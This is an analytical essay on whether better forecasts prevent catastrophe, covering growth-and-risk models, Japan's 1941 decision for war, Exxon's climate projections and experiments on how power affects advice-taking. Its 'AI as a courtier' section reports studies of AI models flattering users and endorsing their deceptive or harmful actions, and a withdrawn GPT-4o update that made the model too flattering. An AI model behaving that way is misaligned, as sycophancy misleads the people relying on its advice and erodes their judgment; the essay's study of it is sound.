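Risk rises while the society is poor and falls once it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. The society in the last row spends three-quarters of its output on safety but still consumes 16 times as much as when it spent nothing.

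A society's chance of surviving for ever is e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the sum of the hazard over all future years, so it can survive only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep that sum finite. In the example, the total risk over all time is about 12% if output grows by 2% a year, and about 6% if it grows by 4%, because the society then spends half as long at each level of technology. If growth stops at an output of 1, the yearly risk stays at 0.1% and catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner warned in his original paper that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if danger increases steeply with the size of the economy and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

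Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the large rise in health's share of spending and the growth of research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak support, however, because patients mostly buy protection for themselves from illnesses they already know about. Protection from a global catastrophe benefits everybody, including people who pay nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

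### When the planner does not see the danger

The model assumes that somebody sees the risk, cares about the future and can buy safety. The pessimists deny that people in power reliably meet any of these conditions. From 1930 to 1974, no government would have restricted CFCs, however rich it was, because none knew that they were harmful. A planner who is unaware of a risk stays in the last column of the table, where risk rises with output.

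To add such a delay to the example, suppose the planner discovers the danger 44 years after safety spending would first have been worthwhile, spends nothing until then, and immediately adopts the best policy afterwards. The table below compares the total risk over all time with and without this delay. In the last column, the delay shrinks as growth speeds up, from 44 years at 2% growth to 22 years at 4% and 11 years at 8%.

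| Yearly growth | Danger seen at once | Danger seen 44 years late | Delay shrinks with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 23% | 28% |
| 2% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| 4% | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| 8% | 3% | 35% | 4% |

With a fixed delay, raising growth from 2% to 4% brings no benefit, and raising it to 8% more than doubles the risk. If discovery speeds up along with everything else, faster growth is safer again, even though the planner is always late. As in the model of harm from error, the result depends on whether foresight improves with technical progress or with the passage of time. Both played a part in the history of CFCs, since technical progress produced the detector but years passed before anyone asked the right question.

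Later versions of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* partly answer this objection. They first argue that acceleration reduces risk because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. This doesn't require a wise planner, as long as the danger depends on the technology and not on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) concede that acceleration can raise total risk given "sufficiently extreme policy failures", or if acceleration is dangerous in itself. Chemists took 44 years to discover what CFCs did, so a delay that may sound extreme can happen in practice.

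The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the more modest claim that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because dangerous technologies already exist and stagnation would leave people exposed to them. The fixed-delay column is consistent with the first part of this claim, since its risk is lowest at a growth rate of about 3%. This is a good argument against stopping progress, but it gives much less guidance on how fast progress should go.

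Acceleration also reduces transition risk, the danger of developing something new, less than it reduces state risk, the danger of living with what already exists. Igniting the atmosphere was a feared transition risk because the danger lay in the first explosion, and waiting another year would not have added to it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. In its model, slower research adds to state risk because people spend more months at each level of capability. The number of new steps stays the same, but people have more time for safety research before each one. In the paper's starting scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and enough safety knowledge to halve the hazard from the beginning would reduce that chance to 50%. Whether slowing down helps depends on how productive the safety research is, which nobody has measured well.

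Even a planner who sees the danger may be unable to achieve safety if a rival won't pay for it too. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that risk doesn't depend mainly on the level of consumption. A rich country may still build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, and wealth doesn't remove that fear. The Montreal Protocol reduced a commercial version of this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, so they gained little by staying out and selling what the others had given up.

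## Japan's decision for war in 1941 and Exxon's climate forecasts

Governments restricted CFCs fairly soon after they understood the damage, which suggests that ignorance had been the main obstacle. In two other cases, the people in charge went ahead despite good forecasts. In the summer of 1941, Japanese officials worked out that their country would lose a war with the United States, and Japan started one a few months later. Scientists at the oil company Exxon accurately predicted global warming from the late 1970s, but the company later disputed the science in public.

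### The mock cabinet

The Japanese government set up the Total War Research Institute in September 1940 to train promising officials. Its first class of about 35 civil servants, military officers and company employees, mostly in their thirties, began work in April 1941. That summer they formed a mock cabinet and played out a war month by month. Kazuo Horiba, who had been on the staff, described the institute to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946), which tried Japan's wartime leaders. He said students heard lectures every day, did physical exercise in the late afternoon, and spent about one month of the year on table-top exercises. He also said that not much could be done with the annual budget of around 160,000 yen.

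The best-known account of the exercise is a 1983 book by the journalist Naoki Inose, based on interviews with the participants. Its Japanese title means "the defeat of summer 1941". The outcome of the exercise depended largely on oil, which the United States had stopped selling to Japan that summer. The nearest alternative supply was in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The mock ministers thought Japan could seize the oilfields but would struggle to bring the oil home, because its enemies would sink merchant ships much faster than Japanese yards could replace them. They concluded that Japan would win the early battles but lose a long war, and that the Soviet Union would join Japan's enemies near the end.

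The institute's *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1* lists the decisions in order. It names countries only by letters, but most are obvious from context. In August 1941 the mock cabinet is short of 300,000 workers and sets a rice ration of 2.1 *go* (roughly 300 grams) a day. In November it invades the Dutch East Indies, and on 10 December it decides to fight the United States. By then it has cut the ration to 1.9 *go*. In July 1942 the ministers can't agree whether to attack the Soviet Union as well, because several insist that the supplies the high command wants are beyond the country's capacity.

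The mock cabinet also went to war. This is weak evidence of what its members would have advised, because an exercise about war has to include a war, but it shows how a series of limited decisions could lead a government into one. The ministers kept negotiating while preparing to fight, and each new step by the other side made the next military measure seem necessary.

In late August the students presented their conclusions to the real cabinet at the prime minister's residence. According to Inose, the war minister, Hideki Tojo, thanked them for their work and told them that a desk exercise was not a war. He said that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 but had won, that wars did not go according to plan, and that the students had left out the unexpected. He also told them not to talk about their work.

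Tojo was right that wars produce surprises, but surprises can favour either side, so they were a reason to be less certain of defeat, not to expect victory. The war with Russia was also a single favourable result, rather like the hydrogen bomb test that led the planners of Castle Bravo not to evacuate anyone. It had ended when the American president, Theodore Roosevelt, brokered a peace, and Japan could not expect the same help in a war against the United States.

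Horiba told the tribunal that the cabinet and the General Staff had nothing to do with the institute's work and never used it. The prosecution was presenting the exercises as preparation for a war of aggression, and Tojo was in the dock, so a former member of staff had good reason to describe the place as a school. Still, he was probably right that nobody had asked the students for a decision. Tojo heard a group of trainees contradict a policy to which his ministry had committed itself, and many ministers would have been tempted to do as he did. (Experiments on power, to which this report comes next, find that it makes people discount advice.)

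### The army's own estimates

The army had also commissioned research that it could not dismiss as a student exercise. After Soviet forces defeated it in 1939, it told Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to study how Japan might fight an economic war. He recruited leading economists, including Hiromi Arisawa, who was on bail and charged with left-wing subversion. In his statement *On the 80th anniversary of the end of the war* (2025), Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said that both the institute and the Akimaru Agency had predicted that defeat was inevitable.

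The economic historian Kuniaki Makino, in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* ("Conclusions of the economic research by the army's Akimaru Agency"), describes several of the agency's surviving reports, which had long been thought lost. One from July 1941 found that within 18 months of joining the war, the United States could make up all of Britain's shortages and still have $8 billion of war supplies to spare for other countries. But it also found that if Germany and Italy sank ships faster than Britain and the United States could build them, Britain would run short of supplies and its resistance would collapse. The report underestimated how many ships American yards could build.

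A more pessimistic companion report on Germany judged that German economic strength would peak in 1941 and then decline unless Germany could use Soviet labour and grain. It concluded that Germany could not sustain a long war against Britain and the United States unless its invasion of the Soviet Union, which had begun in June, was over in about two months. The report recommended that Japan advance south to seize resources, because it expected the Soviet Union to draw closer to Britain and the United States and leave Japan encircled.

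An officer who worked with Akimaru recalled that others had already decided whether to fight, and he treated the research as a question of tactics. He thought the scholars had sensed the mood and had added that even so strong an enemy could surely be broken. Makino concludes that the agency very thoroughly pursued the best means to an end but never questioned the end. The army seems to have regarded the agency's conclusions as consistent with national policy. One economist outside the agency heard a rumour that it had said war with America would be safe.

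The War Ministry's own estimates largely agreed with the students' exercise. In January 1941 Colonel Kikusaburo Okada, who was responsible for estimating war supplies, reported that Japan could probably manage a war in the south if it lasted less than two years and the Soviet Union stayed out, but that a longer war would be very dangerous. In March he estimated that the country's material strength would fall to 75–80% of its starting level in the first year and 65–70% in the second.

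These estimates did restrain the army for a while. Makino quotes a staff officer, Akiho Ishii, who remembered a general belief in early 1941 that Japan would like to take the south by force but couldn't. Officials looked for ways to expand there without provoking the United States, and wrongly judged that occupying southern Indochina was one. When Japanese troops moved in that July, the United States cut off oil. Tojo then asked Okada for a new estimate that assumed war from 1 November. The forecast had barely changed, and Okada still had no confidence in anything beyond two years. But the prospect of staying at peace had become much worse, and this time the estimate didn't restrain the army.

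### Sure losses and gambles

Makino's 2018 book on the economists and the decision for war explains the change with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one of their experiments, people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss is larger, at 3,200, but 92% of people chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the present situation, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They also tend to give small chances too much weight. Together, these tendencies make a gamble attractive when it offers even a slim chance of avoiding a loss.

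According to Makino, Japan's leaders thought that if they stayed at peace under the embargo, Japan would run out of oil and grow weak within two or three years. They thought war would probably end in disaster, but saw a small chance that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, Britain would give in and the Americans would lose interest. So they could understand the forecast of defeat and still prefer to fight.

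Suppose, for example, that accepting American terms brings a certain loss of 64 units, while war brings national ruin, a loss of 100, if it fails and no loss if it succeeds. If the felt loss is the square root of the actual loss, the certain loss of 64 feels like 8 and ruin feels like 10.

| Chance of defeat | Average loss from war | Felt loss from war | Choice by average loss (peace costs 64) | Choice by felt loss (peace feels like 8) |
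|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 6 | War | War |
| 75% | 75 | 7.5 | Peace | War |
| 85% | 85 | 8.5 | Peace | Peace |

Someone who minimises the average loss chooses peace once the chance of defeat passes 64%, while someone who goes by felt loss waits until it passes 80%. (The curve and probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 give almost the same figure, about 81%.) If leaders go by felt loss, a correct forecast that puts the chance of defeat between 64% and 80% therefore fails to prevent the war.

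The decision also depends on the reference point. Suppose a leader has the same facts and forecast as the one in the middle row of the table, but has already written off the 64 units. Peace no longer feels like a loss to him. War offers a 25% chance of winning back 64, which feels like a gain of 8, and a 75% chance of losing another 36, which feels like a loss of 6. On average, war feels like a loss of 2.5 (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 6), so he chooses peace.

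Kobayashi (2025), in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦* ("The war decision against the United States seen through prospect theory"), applies the theory differently. In his view, the sure loss was withdrawal from China. The army, which effectively made the decision for war, thought the Americans were demanding this. By 1940 it had grown from 17 divisions to 49, and military spending had risen from 11% of the government's budget to almost 40% in four years. In 1938 the General Staff had planned to wind the China war down if it was not settled by 1940, but then gave way to commanders in the field. Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference before the emperor on 5 November 1941 that Japan's sacrifices in China had to bear fruit. He said Japan had sent a million men there and had suffered over 100,000 dead, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen in costs.

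None of those losses could be recovered, so they were no reason to accept more. Defeat by the United States would also force Japan out of China, and would destroy much else. Kobayashi compares defeat with withdrawal and finds that a rational army would have withdrawn.

He acknowledges the weaknesses of prospect theory, which is based on laboratory choices with stated probabilities, describes individuals rather than groups, and doesn't explain how people settle on a reference point. He criticises an earlier study by Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte for treating everyone at the government's liaison conferences as a single decision-maker. They also relied on records from July to December 1941, when what participants said could have come from pressure to agree with the group.

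Kobayashi's conclusion that war was the inevitable choice goes too far. Prospect theory describes tendencies, and 8% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the certain loss. Fumimaro Konoe, prime minister until October 1941, would apparently have taken it too. According to Friar Musings' personal blog post *Momentum to War* (2026), he told the American ambassador through intermediaries that he would drop Japan's hardest terms if he could meet President Roosevelt alone. Kobayashi also attributes much of the choice to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. But loss aversion cannot explain a preference between two losses. If every loss felt twice as bad, the figures in the table would be 16 and 15 instead of 8 and 7.5, and the leader would still choose war.

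The worst problem is that Makino and Kobayashi can both make the theory fit while disagreeing about what the sure loss was. Ordinary calculation may also explain the decision. Japan's oil stocks were shrinking every month and the American navy was growing, so a government that thought war unavoidable had a reason to fight early. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need to know what odds the leaders privately gave themselves, and few leaders wrote any down.

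### Exxon's projections

Exxon's leaders faced no pressure comparable to the oil embargo on Japan. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected all the projections they could find in internal documents and scientific papers by company scientists from 1977 to 2003. Some came from the company scientists' own models, and others from outside research the scientists had reported to their managers. The three researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed and counted it as accurate if the two agreed within the margin of uncertainty. In a second test, they compared warming relative to the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences, so that a wrong guess about future emissions would not make a good climate model look inaccurate.

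Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. They averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government projections of the period. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced a "discernible human influence" in 1995.

Meanwhile, the company's public statements stressed doubt. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on unproven models or speculation. Supran and his colleagues concluded that such statements contradicted what the company's own scientists had found.

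ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It said its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had misrepresented honest internal debate as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a New York judge who praised its staff for their diligence in 2019. He had rejected a claim that the company misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, but he said explicitly that he was not absolving it of responsibility for climate change. The company's claim that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists is largely true, since its scientists published much of their work in journals. Their publications weaken the charge of secrecy but not the claim that the company had good foresight. If its understanding matched the science of the time, its executives had little basis for calling the models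 speculation.

Exxon's incentives differed from the Japanese army's because most of the climate damage from its oil fell on other people. Suppose a barrel of oil earns a company $10 and does $30 of damage to the climate, of which 1% falls on the company and its owners. A selfish company compares $10 with 30 cents and keeps drilling. If a better forecast doubles the estimated damage, the company compares $10 with 60 cents and still keeps drilling. The estimate would have to rise to more than 33 times its original value before stopping was in the company's interest. A company that gives no weight to other people's losses can therefore keep drilling with a perfect forecast, without gambling or deceiving itself.

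Even a company that counted everyone's losses in full might still have kept drilling, even ignoring the fuel's value to its customers. If rivals replace 70% of any oil that one company leaves in the ground, leaving a barrel there prevents only $9 of damage and costs the company $10 in profit. But a law that binds all producers removes most of this excuse, because rivals can no longer replace the oil. The public statements are therefore harder to defend than the drilling, since casting doubt on the science made such a law less likely.

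### Hindsight and contrary forecasts

Once a disaster has happened, it is easy to find somebody who predicted it. Popular accounts overstate the accuracy of the Total War Research Institute when they say it foresaw almost the whole course of the Pacific war. The record of its exercise has Germany and the United States at war by November 1941, before Japan joins in, whereas Germany declared war on the United States only after Pearl Harbor. It has air raids on Tokyo burning down 32,000 houses and claiming 172,000 victims by March 1942, but Tokyo suffered only one small raid that year. It also has the Soviet Union lending the Americans bases by that spring, though the Soviet Union stayed neutral towards Japan until August 1945. The students were right about the outcome and about shipping, which mattered most, but a minister in August 1941 could not have known which parts of the forecast to trust.

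Supran and his colleagues partly avoided this problem by assessing every projection they could find, including the inaccurate ones. Their sample still depends on which documents survived and became public. The projections are also not independent successes, because they share much of the same physics and are tested against the same temperature record. If the climate had warmed half as fast for a reason nobody had modelled, most of them would have failed together.

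The objection about contrary forecasts is more serious for Japan than for Exxon. Japanese leaders had estimates that a short war was feasible and that Britain might collapse, and some historians still argue that Japan could have obtained a negotiated peace. So it isn't accurate to say that the leaders knew they would lose. *Planning for War*, an essay on the army's elite officers, treats as a puzzle why men trained to study other countries' strength ignored what they had learned. They may have done so partly because their research also contained what they wanted to hear. Exxon's executives could also point to scientists who doubted global warming, but their own staff were not among the main doubters.

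The most serious weakness of both cases as evidence is that they came to attention because of the harm that followed. Suppose that leaders receive 1,000 sound warnings and heed 900. The 100 disasters that follow produce trials, archives and books, while most of the averted harms leave little record. A historian who started with the disasters would find that leaders had ignored the warning every time. CFCs are a rare example of a harm that people foresaw, stopped and could still measure afterwards. The Japan and Exxon cases therefore refute the claim that foresight always brings restraint, but they do not show how often good forecasts fail to change a decision.

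### Whether more accurate forecasts would have helped

A better forecast might have helped Japan, but only if it had been very pessimistic or had come in a more useful form. In the example, telling a leader that the chance of defeat is 75% does not stop the war, but convincing him that it is 85% does. The Akimaru Agency's report on Germany contained a test with a date, which was more useful than a probability. Germany had to defeat the Soviet Union in about two months. It invaded on 22 June, so it had failed the test by the end of August. Japan's leaders still approved a plan on 15 November that relied on their allies to help bring Britain down, and they made the final decision for war on 1 December, four days before the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow began.

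Japan's leaders mainly lacked judgment, especially about when to stop. They treated the money and lives already lost as a reason to commit more, and they did not reconsider their plan when the condition for its success was not met. An agreement in July to drop the plan if Germany hadn't won by September would probably have helped them more than another economic survey, provided the army had kept to it.

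The Japanese leaders' values were also at fault. When Tojo listed the sacrifices made in China, he mentioned no Chinese victims. If Kobayashi is right that the army effectively made the decision, it was in the same position as Exxon in that most of the harm from its choice would fall on others. The army was weighing its own humiliation against a war that killed some three million Japanese, among others.

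A more accurate forecast would have done little to change Exxon's conduct, because the company's forecasts were already good and it would bear only a small share of the damage. It lacked concern for other people's losses, or a law that made it act as if it had some. In the example, a tax of $30 a barrel would turn the $10 profit into a $20 loss unless customers paid most of the tax, which would give the company a strong reason to take its scientists seriously. Its forecasts might have been more useful to voters and governments if it had promoted them instead of questioning the models. But by the 1980s governments had similar projections from their own scientists, and most did little in response.

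## Experiments on what power does to judgment

When Tojo told the trainees that a desk exercise was not a war, power may have been affecting his judgment. But men who dislike contradiction may also be more likely to become war ministers, and the two explanations are hard to separate using historical cases. Psychologists can separate them in experiments by assigning power at random, at least in small amounts. The pessimists' second premise is only that judgment improves more slowly than capability. If power also makes judgment worse, the error rate in the model of harm rises along with the number of decisions and the damage from each mistake.

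### Power and advice

Most of the relevant experiments use the same procedure. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise the first answer. Researchers calculate

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a university charges $30,000 a year, then changes the guess to $32,000 after learning that an adviser said $40,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.2. When two people are equally well informed, averaging their estimates, which means a weight of 0.5, usually works best, but most people stay much closer to their own first answer.

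See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, proposed that power raises people's confidence in their own judgment, which leads them to take less advice and makes their final answers less accurate. In one of their experiments, 254 adults guessed how much money was in three jars of coins. A third of them then wrote about a time when they had power, a third about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Finally, they saw another person's answers, which were always correct to the nearest dollar.

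| What participants wrote about | Confidence in first guess (1 to 7) | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Recent meals | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Lacking power | 3.90 | 0.28 |

The groups' first guesses were about equally accurate, so those who remembered having power had no good reason to be more confident.

Because the advice in that experiment was always right, anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse. In another experiment, 126 students wrote about either having or lacking power, then estimated the fees at seven universities with real advice of varying quality from earlier participants. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the others. Their confidence was also less well calibrated to their accuracy. They overestimated how many of their seven estimates were right by 2.8, compared with 2.1 for the others.

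The evidence that power made their final answers less accurate is weaker. The powerful missed the true fee by $10,015 on average and the others by $8,748, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if power had no effect. The article's discussion nevertheless calls the difference significant. A second comparison is more convincing. Had they split the difference with the adviser every time, the powerful would have done $1,542 better and the others $498 better, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. (The article gives an effect size of 0.45 for this comparison, but its own test statistic implies about 0.05, so the decimal point has probably slipped.)

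See and colleagues assigned power at random but only measured confidence, so something other than confidence could have made the more confident participants less receptive to advice.

Their evidence from real workplaces is even weaker. They asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked each person's colleagues how open that person was to advice. The correlation was −0.09, so power accounted for less than 1% of the variation in openness. It became statistically significant only after they adjusted for the person's sex, how long the colleagues had known them, and whether the colleagues thought them a good leader. Colleagues strongly associated good leadership with taking advice, so a manager who wants a good reputation has some reason to listen.

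Nathanael Fast and colleagues tested the link between power and overconfidence more directly in five experiments published in 2012. People who felt powerful were too sure of their own knowledge and lost money because of it. In one experiment, the researchers assigned participants to powerful and subordinate roles instead of asking them to recall memories. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent, which suggests that a high position has this effect only when it makes people feel powerful.

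### Larger effects, with data that need checking

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects. In its first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of people in photographs. Those who had written about having power completely ignored the advice they were given on 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% in the control group and 25.7% among those who had written about lacking power.

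Their second experiment, with 132 students, closely resembled the coin-jar experiment by See and colleagues and used much the same writing task. Participants who remembered having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, while those who remembered lacking it gave 0.63. The gap was 0.49, compared with 0.09 in the experiment by See and colleagues. The students were paid for accurate answers and the advice came from a different source, but these differences don't obviously explain an effect five times as large.

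In Tost and colleagues' third experiment, which had 199 participants, some advisers were experts who had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session. People who remembered having power ignored these experts on 56.0% of judgments, compared with 6.7% for people who remembered lacking it. Tost and colleagues propose that powerful people see an expert as a rival. In the fourth experiment, 202 adults wrote about having power. Those who learned that they would later work with their adviser ignored experts on 15.1% of judgments, compared with 38.7% for those who expected to compete with the adviser.

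These results, if right, matter a good deal for anyone designing an advisory system, but their data need independent confirmation. Many Co-Authors, an online project about the origin of the data in Francesca Gino's papers, lists all four experiments as hers. Its entries come from her co-authors, and nobody has vetted them. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed Gino after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. She denies misconduct. The four papers that critics publicly questioned in 2023 were on other subjects, so the investigation does not show a problem with the advice experiments. Until other researchers repeat those experiments with new data, the smaller effects that See and colleagues found are a safer guide.

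### What ignoring advice costs

A simple model shows how much accuracy is at stake. Suppose a decision-maker and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If the decision-maker gives the advice a weight of w, then

typical final error = typical error of one person × √((1 − w)² + w²).

| Weight on advice | Final error, as a share of one person's error |
|---|---|
| 0 (advice ignored) | 100% |
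| 0.19 (powerful group in See and colleagues) | 83% |
| 0.25 (powerless group with the same kind of advice) | 79% |
| 0.5 (difference split) | 71% |

Power raises the typical error from 79% to 83% of one person's error, an increase of about 5%. The observed increase was about 14%, so some of it was probably due to chance. Both groups lost more accuracy from ordinary reluctance to take advice than the powerful group lost from feeling powerful.

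In the earlier model of harm, a 5% rise in the error rate would raise the yearly harm done by a principal with AI from 100 units to 105. That increase is small, but the optimists' case requires the error rate to fall to a fiftieth of its old value, and the experiments give no sign that feeling powerful lowers it.

Guessing university fees is a poor model of a decision to go to war. An average increase in error of 5% can hide a few cases in which someone ignores the one warning that mattered, and the harm then has little to do with the average.

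### Remembered power and real power

Writing about power for a few minutes is a very mild treatment, and it may also suggest to participants what the researcher expects. Someone who has just described being in charge may act decisively because that seems to be the point of the exercise. Related research on posture has replicated poorly. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that 42 people who held either expansive or cramped postures for a couple of minutes differed afterwards in their hormones and their appetite for risk. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change. Although the experiment tested posture rather than memories, it shows that people can report feeling powerful without acting any differently.

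It is also unclear whether the experiments mainly show the effects of power or of powerlessness. In the coin-jar experiment by See and colleagues, only the powerful group differed from the control group. In the first experiment by Tost and colleagues, the powerless group differed from the control group more clearly than the powerful group did, so much of the total effect came from people who felt weak and deferred to others. Many experiments can't distinguish the two effects because they have no control group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) is a quantitative review focused on people with little power.

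See and colleagues acknowledged a good argument for the opposite prediction. Other research finds that powerful people concentrate better on whatever serves their goals, so they might use more advice when they want an accurate answer and good advice is readily available.

Real office may distort judgment less or more than these experiments suggest. A minister has permanent staff, political opponents and an audit office that can correct an overconfident guess. But he also holds power for years, and his advisers may depend on him for promotion. The participants received honest advice, whereas a minister whose staff tell him what he wants to hear can go wrong even if he listens carefully.

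### More followers and more options

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided the problem of remembered power by giving people real control over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid. They could choose an option that benefited the whole group, or one that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much discretion the leader had over payouts. These two variables make the experiment one of the closest laboratory equivalents of amplification, since the number of followers corresponds to reach and discretion corresponds to capability.

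In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more discretion were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Some of this may be opportunity more than a change of character, because a leader with more options has more ways to take money. A second study followed 240 participants over time. Honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start.

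These experiments are about the leaders' values rather than the accuracy of their predictions. The leaders could see what they were taking from the group, so a better forecast would not have helped the followers.

Mead (2018) also treated testosterone as a trait that might make some people easier to corrupt. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes how the researchers told all 206 participants that they had scored highest on a leadership test, then made only half of them "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. This design sensibly separated the effect of having power from the effect of hearing that one deserves it. The researchers proposed that power corrupts by increasing narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement.

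Other evidence suggests that power brings out the character people already have. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that people who felt powerful behaved more selfishly if they said being moral mattered little to them, and less selfishly if they said it mattered a lot. This pattern appeared in both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, participants could take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 on average. Among those who had written about having power, people who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and people who cared a lot took about 5.5.

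The two findings about character conflict less than they appear to. DeCelles and colleagues measured one decision shortly after a writing task, while Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty helped at first but stopped helping as leaders kept exercising power. Choosing principled people may therefore be worthwhile but not enough if they stay in charge for long. Both experiments used small sums of money, and we can't tell from either how long a principled official would stay principled.

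### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained in neurology, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding great power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 signs, including excessive confidence in one's own judgment, contempt for advice and a loss of contact with reality. A diagnosis required at least three signs, including at least one of the five that did not already belong to an established personality disorder. Owen and Davidson thought the syndrome appeared after a person gained power and usually faded once they lost it.

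Owen and Davidson applied their criteria to American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. They concluded that George W. Bush and a few prime ministers, including Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, had developed the syndrome. But they worked from biographies and the public record, not clinical examinations. They also knew how each leader's decisions had turned out, which could have influenced whether they judged a gamble reckless or bold. They had no comparison group of people with similar personalities who never gained power, so they could not show that power caused the change. The syndrome is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis.

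Even if all their diagnoses were correct, most of the leaders they studied did not develop the condition. The proposal is a useful list of warning signs for a cabinet to watch for, but it provides little evidence of how often power damages judgment.

### AI as a courtier

An AI adviser doesn't compete with its user for office, so powerful people might listen to it more readily than to a human expert. But it can also show what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. This arises partly because developers train models using people's ratings of answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

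In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 leading models and human advisers responded when people described something they had done. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the description mentioned deception or manipulation. The researchers also used posts from an online forum whose members judge who is at fault in personal disputes. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

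Two further experiments involved 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about a quarter more convinced that they were in the right, and about a tenth less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

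The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that people would have done better with no AI. Friends often take our side too. The experiment also measured what people said they would do about a quarrel, not what they did. Companies have since replaced the models of 2025 with newer ones, which may flatter more or less. Companies can adjust this behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. But a company that makes its model more candid may lose some of the users who prefer flattery.

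Sycophancy can do the same damage as ignoring advice, even to a user who listens. Suppose a user thinks a project will cost $30 million and an honest adviser would say $40 million. A sycophantic adviser moves halfway towards the user and says $35 million. If the user sensibly averages the two estimates, the result is $32.5 million, instead of the $35 million that honest advice would have produced. The user has given the honest opinion a weight of only 0.25, the same weight that the powerless group gave advice in the experiment with real advice. If a user with the same sycophantic adviser gives advice a weight of 0.19, the honest opinion gets a weight of less than 0.1.

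The user can't see that this has happened. Estimates of $30 million and $35 million look close, so he will probably feel surer of his own. Experiments with ordinary AI users also find overconfidence, for reasons beyond flattery. If several of his officials consult the same model after telling it what he thinks, he may hear the same flattering figure from all of them and mistake it for independent confirmation.

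No published experiment appears to have given leaders more power through AI and measured the effect on their judgment. The studies of power used human advisers, and Cheng and colleagues studied ordinary people in private disputes. Nobody yet knows whether the two effects reinforce each other in office. An official who already discounts advice might be harder to flatter because he would ignore the AI too, or he might make an exception for an AI that keeps agreeing with him.

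## Experiments that gave decision-makers an AI adviser

The studies of power mostly examined whether people listen to human advisers. Other experiments come closer to testing the optimists' claim that AI can directly raise foresight. Researchers give some people an AI adviser and others none, then compare how well the two groups do. Most of these experiments use puzzles or invented cases, but one in Kenya followed people making real decisions with their own money.

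### A business adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms, and nine in ten made between about $15 and $340 in monthly profit.

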